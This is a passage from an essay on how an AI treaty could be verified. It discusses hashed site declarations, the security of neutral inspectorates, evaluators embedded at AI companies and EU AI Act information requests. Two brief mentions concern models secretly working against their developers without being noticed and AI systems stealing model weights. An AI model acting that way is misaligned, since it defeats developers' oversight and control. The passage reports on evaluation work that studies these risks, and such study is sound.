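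The other addresses stay secret only if the government adds random padding, a long random number, to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise anyone can guess an entry, hash the guess and compare the result with the entry's hash. If each entry held only coordinates to the nearest minute, as under START, there would be about three million possible entries for the contiguous United States. A single powerful graphics card can compute around ten billion hashes a second, so it could try them all in under a millisecond.

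Without padding, opening one address would expose three more. One of the ten hashes belongs to a neighbouring entry, and the card could match it to a place in less than a thousandth of a second. Another covers a pair of entries, and the card could try all of the roughly nine trillion pairs of places in 15 minutes. The other eight each cover at least four entries, which gives too many combinations to try. If every entry is padded with its own 256-bit random number, a guesser also has to find that number among about 10^77 possibilities, so even the neighbouring entry is safe.

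Philippe and colleagues add a second random number, supplied by the inspectors, to each entry. This proves that the government wrote the list after receiving the number instead of submitting an old one. An entry can also have layers. The government might first open the layer with a site's location and type, and reveal the number of warheads only shortly before an inspection. For a data centre, the inner layer could hold the chip count and serial numbers.

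A government with a list of existing sites can prove that a place is on it, but can't prove that a place is not on it without revealing every entry. Philippe and colleagues solve this by giving an entry to every point on a map grid, whether or not anything is there. Their grid over North Korea has 151,200 points, of which they expected only 100 to 200 to hold sites. The hash tree has 18 levels, so each proof takes 18 hashes, or 576 bytes.

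The grid lets the United States challenge North Korea about a suspicious place by sending its coordinates. North Korea would then open the entry for that point. If the entry contained a site, the two sides would plan an inspection for later. If it was empty, inspectors would go there soon, and finding a weapons plant would prove the declaration false. A government that expected such challenges would have good reason to declare everything at the start.

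Large data centres would fit this scheme better than small ones. A grid square in a city might contain several small clusters, and opening its entry would reveal all of them. The rival would also learn from each challenge whether a place was on the list, so a treaty would need to limit the number of challenges, just as it would need to limit requests about hidden containers.

A verifier can also test the list by opening entries at random. If a tenth of the 1,024 entries were false, opening 30 would give a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false entry and leave the other 994 sealed. But this tests only the sites on the list, so a cluster that the government left out would have to be found another way.

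The name "escrow" is a little misleading, because an escrow agent normally holds something and hands it over when certain conditions are met. Here the declaring government keeps the data, and nobody else can open an entry. If it refused to open one, the other side would face the same uncertainty as inspectors at a locked gate in Iraq.

Chips also move and change owners more often than weapons plants do. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) adapts the method to track individual warheads. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of commitments in which every new entry depends on the previous one, so a government cannot rewrite the warhead's history. Each update comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the change obeyed the treaty, for example that the warhead did not go to a forbidden location. The design combines an American and a Russian hash function so that each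 government has to trust only its own. The project's team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

A proof of this kind shows that the records follow the rules, but the records could still be false. Perry expects the two countries' own inventory systems to supply accurate data, because a government that kept a false second database might lose track of real warheads. An AI company has a similar reason to keep accurate records, since each leading chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. But if a government bought chips for a secret project, those chips might never enter the company's records.

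Sealed lists and a neutral body would work well together. The body could choose entries at random, inspect those sites, and tell the rival only whether the entries were accurate. In the example above, the body would learn 30 addresses instead of 1,024, and the rival would learn none. This would protect the list of sites but not the work done there. Baker and colleagues consider declaring who owns the chips less sensitive than declaring how they are used. For declarations of use, a treaty would still need something like the sealed room.

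### Whether the body could keep secrets

A neutral body that stored companies' secrets would attract spies, as the OPCW did in 2018. That April, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports. According to the Dutch government, they parked a hired car at a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The boot held an antenna and other equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network and collecting staff login details. Dutch military intelligence interrupted the operation on 13 April and expelled the men the same day.

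At the time, the OPCW was dealing with the poisoning in Salisbury, which Britain blamed on Russia, and with an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, a Russian ally. The Dutch government also said the officers had planned to travel on to Spiez, Switzerland, where a laboratory analyses samples for the OPCW. Russia denied wrongdoing and called the trip routine.

Russian officers targeted the OPCW even though Russia was a member, could already read other members' declarations and took part in the organisation's decisions. Dutch counterintelligence stopped them. A neutral body has no counterintelligence service of its own, so it depends on its host state's. An AI body would need a host that both Washington and Beijing trusted, and the host's intelligence service would have to watch the body closely enough to protect it.

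The attack in The Hague relied on a wireless network, so it would have failed against a building that met the SL5 draft's rules. The neutral body could adopt the same rules and receive declarations on encrypted disks. This would slow the body's work, but a company would gain little from protecting its secrets to SL5 if it then sent copies to an office with ordinary security.

Vetting the staff would be harder than protecting the building. A government can check an applicant against police and intelligence files, but an international organisation would have to ask the applicant's own government, which might itself want the secrets. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who was an under-secretary-general of the United Nations, secretly worked for the CIA for more than two years before he defected in 1978. He mostly told the Americans about his own government, but an official in his position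 could also have passed on the UN's secrets.

Pairing inspectors from rival countries would make it harder for either to falsify a finding, but it wouldn't stop both from reporting to their own governments. The body could limit what each inspector could reveal by letting each team see only one company's records. But somebody would then have to compare the teams' findings, because a government could hide a forbidden training run by dividing it among several companies.

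Even with loyal staff, collecting many companies' secrets in one place would create a new risk. Suppose ten companies and the neutral body each had a 2 percent chance of a serious break-in every year, and the body held copies of all ten companies' secrets. The chance of a particular company's secrets being stolen would rise from 2 percent to about 4 percent. The chance of all ten companies' secrets being stolen in the same year would rise from almost zero to 2 percent.

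METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for several companies, is a small example of such a target. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who knows what, partly to reduce the harm a disloyal employee could do.

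In August, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months for all its projects, far less than the SL5 draft assumes a state could spend on one attack. A neutral body would be safer if it stored as little data as possible, for instance by keeping only hashes at its headquarters and reading the records at the companies' own sites.

Money and technology would not settle accusations of leaking. Iran's charges against the IAEA show how hard it is for an inspectorate to prove that it kept a secret. UNSCOM's help with American eavesdropping gave governments a reason to doubt an inspectorate's assurances that it had. A company would be better protected if it could check exactly what the neutral body had received, as Daley recommends.

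### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Two experiments in 2026 tested parts of this idea without involving a rival state. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The evaluators would look for dangerous behaviour in models and weaknesses in safeguards, not treaty breaches, but like a neutral body they would see a company's secrets and have to decide what to tell the public.

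Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Their access roughly matches that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing the withheld text. Anthropic is developing two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish.

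OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will send a team of six for four months to assess, among other things, whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

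The European Commission's requests for information, which a later part of this section covers in detail, are the other experiment. The arrangements differ in what they disclose and how they protect it:

| Arrangement | Who learns the secrets | What they receive | What limits further disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR employees | Access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute |
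| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and talks with researchers | Redactions of confidential information, and limits on using what staff say |
| European Commission's requests | Commission officials | Companies' accounts of how they prevent theft, work with outside evaluators and monitor use | A legal duty to protect trade secrets and source code |

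Under the rule on redactions, Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess. This rule would carry over well to a treaty, because managed access can leave inspectors unable to reach a conclusion. A neutral body could report that it had found no breach but had been unable to check part of a site, without describing what was there.

Apollo's terms are weaker on what employees reveal. Apollo may not publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This protects a company from rumours, but a government that was breaking a treaty would be unlikely to confirm an employee's account of the breach.

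Employees may also hesitate to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, staff who can't tell which conversations are allowed will probably say less. A treaty would need to define a protected channel to the neutral body, and companies would have to exempt that channel from their secrecy rules.

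The companies choose their evaluators, so these arrangements are a poor test of neutrality. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to work as an evaluator and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they have other significant business. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect trade secrets.

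These evaluators also don't face the hardest problem for an AI treaty, because a company that trusts METR with its training records has no reason to think METR will pass them to the Chinese government. If half of METR's staff were Chinese nationals proposed by that government, American companies would probably offer much less access.

### Brussels asks how companies prevent theft

The European Union gives an outside authority legal power to demand some of the same information. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to protect the models, and the buildings that house them, against theft and attack. The European Commission has been able to enforce this and other duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission's *Article 91* summarises its power to request documents and information. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose.

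The Commission first used this power in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said it wanted to know how developers stopped people or AI systems from stealing their models, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It also asked how much access outside evaluators had and how companies monitored the use of their released models. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that these requests concerned copyright and training data, and that the security questions were a separate set.

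Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the security questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported in October that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the Commission had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. A company that ignores a request risks a fine, and breaking the Act's rules can cost it up to 3 percent of its annual turnover.

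A company's honest description of its defences may show a thief where they are weak. *Article 78* of the EU AI Act therefore obliges the Commission, and everyone else who helps apply the law, to protect trade secrets and source code. Companies send many of their documents under the Act through a secure platform that the Commission runs. As with the IAEA's similar protections, someone could still break into the authority that holds the documents.

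The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through an online connection or other technical means, including source code. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it need not rely on companies' statements. Companies would have to send the Commission copies of their weights if it ran the models on its own computers, but the weights could stay on the companies' servers if the test environments only connected to models there.

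This is closer to treaty verification than the embedded evaluators are, because companies must answer whether or not they trust the authority. To an American company, the Commission is also a foreign government. In July 2026 it fined Google 890 million euros under a different law, so American companies may not see it as neutral. But the Commission is not racing the United States to build the most powerful AI, and Chinese officials do not staff it. So even if American companies are willing to answer the Commission, a negotiator could learn little from that about whether they would answer a body that China helped run.

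### Whether great powers would accept someone else's word

The United States and the Soviet Union usually checked each other directly. After their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors at a time lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In the database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed, bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time.

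Panda and McKeon distinguish two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI often confuse. The IAEA checks whether civilian nuclear programmes are really civilian, and one agency can do this for every country. In arms control, each party decides for itself whether the others are keeping their promises. A limit on the most powerful AI models would be much closer to arms control. Scher and colleagues accept this in their draft treaty. Washington and Beijing would each run their own verification effort, based on their intelligence services, and the neutral body could not withhold anything from either.

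Governments have good reasons to want the evidence themselves. A mistake by the neutral body would damage its staff's reputations, but it might also endanger the country that had relied on it. Intelligence analysts can also combine an inspector's raw data with intercepted messages or spies' reports that their government would never give to an international body. An organisation whose members can block appointments or withhold money may hesitate to accuse a powerful member.

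The Iraq war is evidence for both sides of this argument. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. So a great power might ignore a neutral finding that contradicts its own analysts. But the inspectors were right, even though the American analysts who disagreed with them had access to secret intelligence.

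A neutral body can also work alongside national intelligence. The test-ban treaty lets members request an inspection based on what their own satellites and sensors detect. Under an AI treaty, the body could similarly check declared sites while each government looks for undeclared ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that a neutral body's finding is harder for other countries to dismiss as politically motivated than an accusation from Washington or Beijing.

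The 95 percent figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. Two countries can easily arrange to inspect each other, so they have little need for a separate organisation. The treaties in the database also mostly covered objects that, unlike model weights, a rival's inspectors could look at without being able to copy. The case for a neutral body is therefore stronger for AI than it was for missiles.

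Each government could also check the evidence without possessing it, in the sealed room that Cankaya proposes. The neutral body could guard the room, choose which segments to check and supply the third set of computers. Washington would then rely on its own machines for the result, and Beijing would not have to send Washington any records. Nobody has yet built such a room.

Governments could start testing such equipment together before they agree on a treaty. Daley's example is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the test ban's monitoring system. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises. Joint tests would also show each government how often the equipment raised false alarms, which would matter when the body first reported an alarm.

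Ambiguous results would still cause disputes. If the body found a six-hour gap in a data centre's records and could not tell whether it came from a power failure or a hidden training run, the rival would want the underlying records, which the company would want to keep secret. Daley points out that no cryptographic protocol can decide who should judge such evidence. The two governments could agree in advance that the neutral body would inspect the data centre after any unexplained gap above a certain length, and that the rival would receive the records only if the inspectors could not explain the gap.
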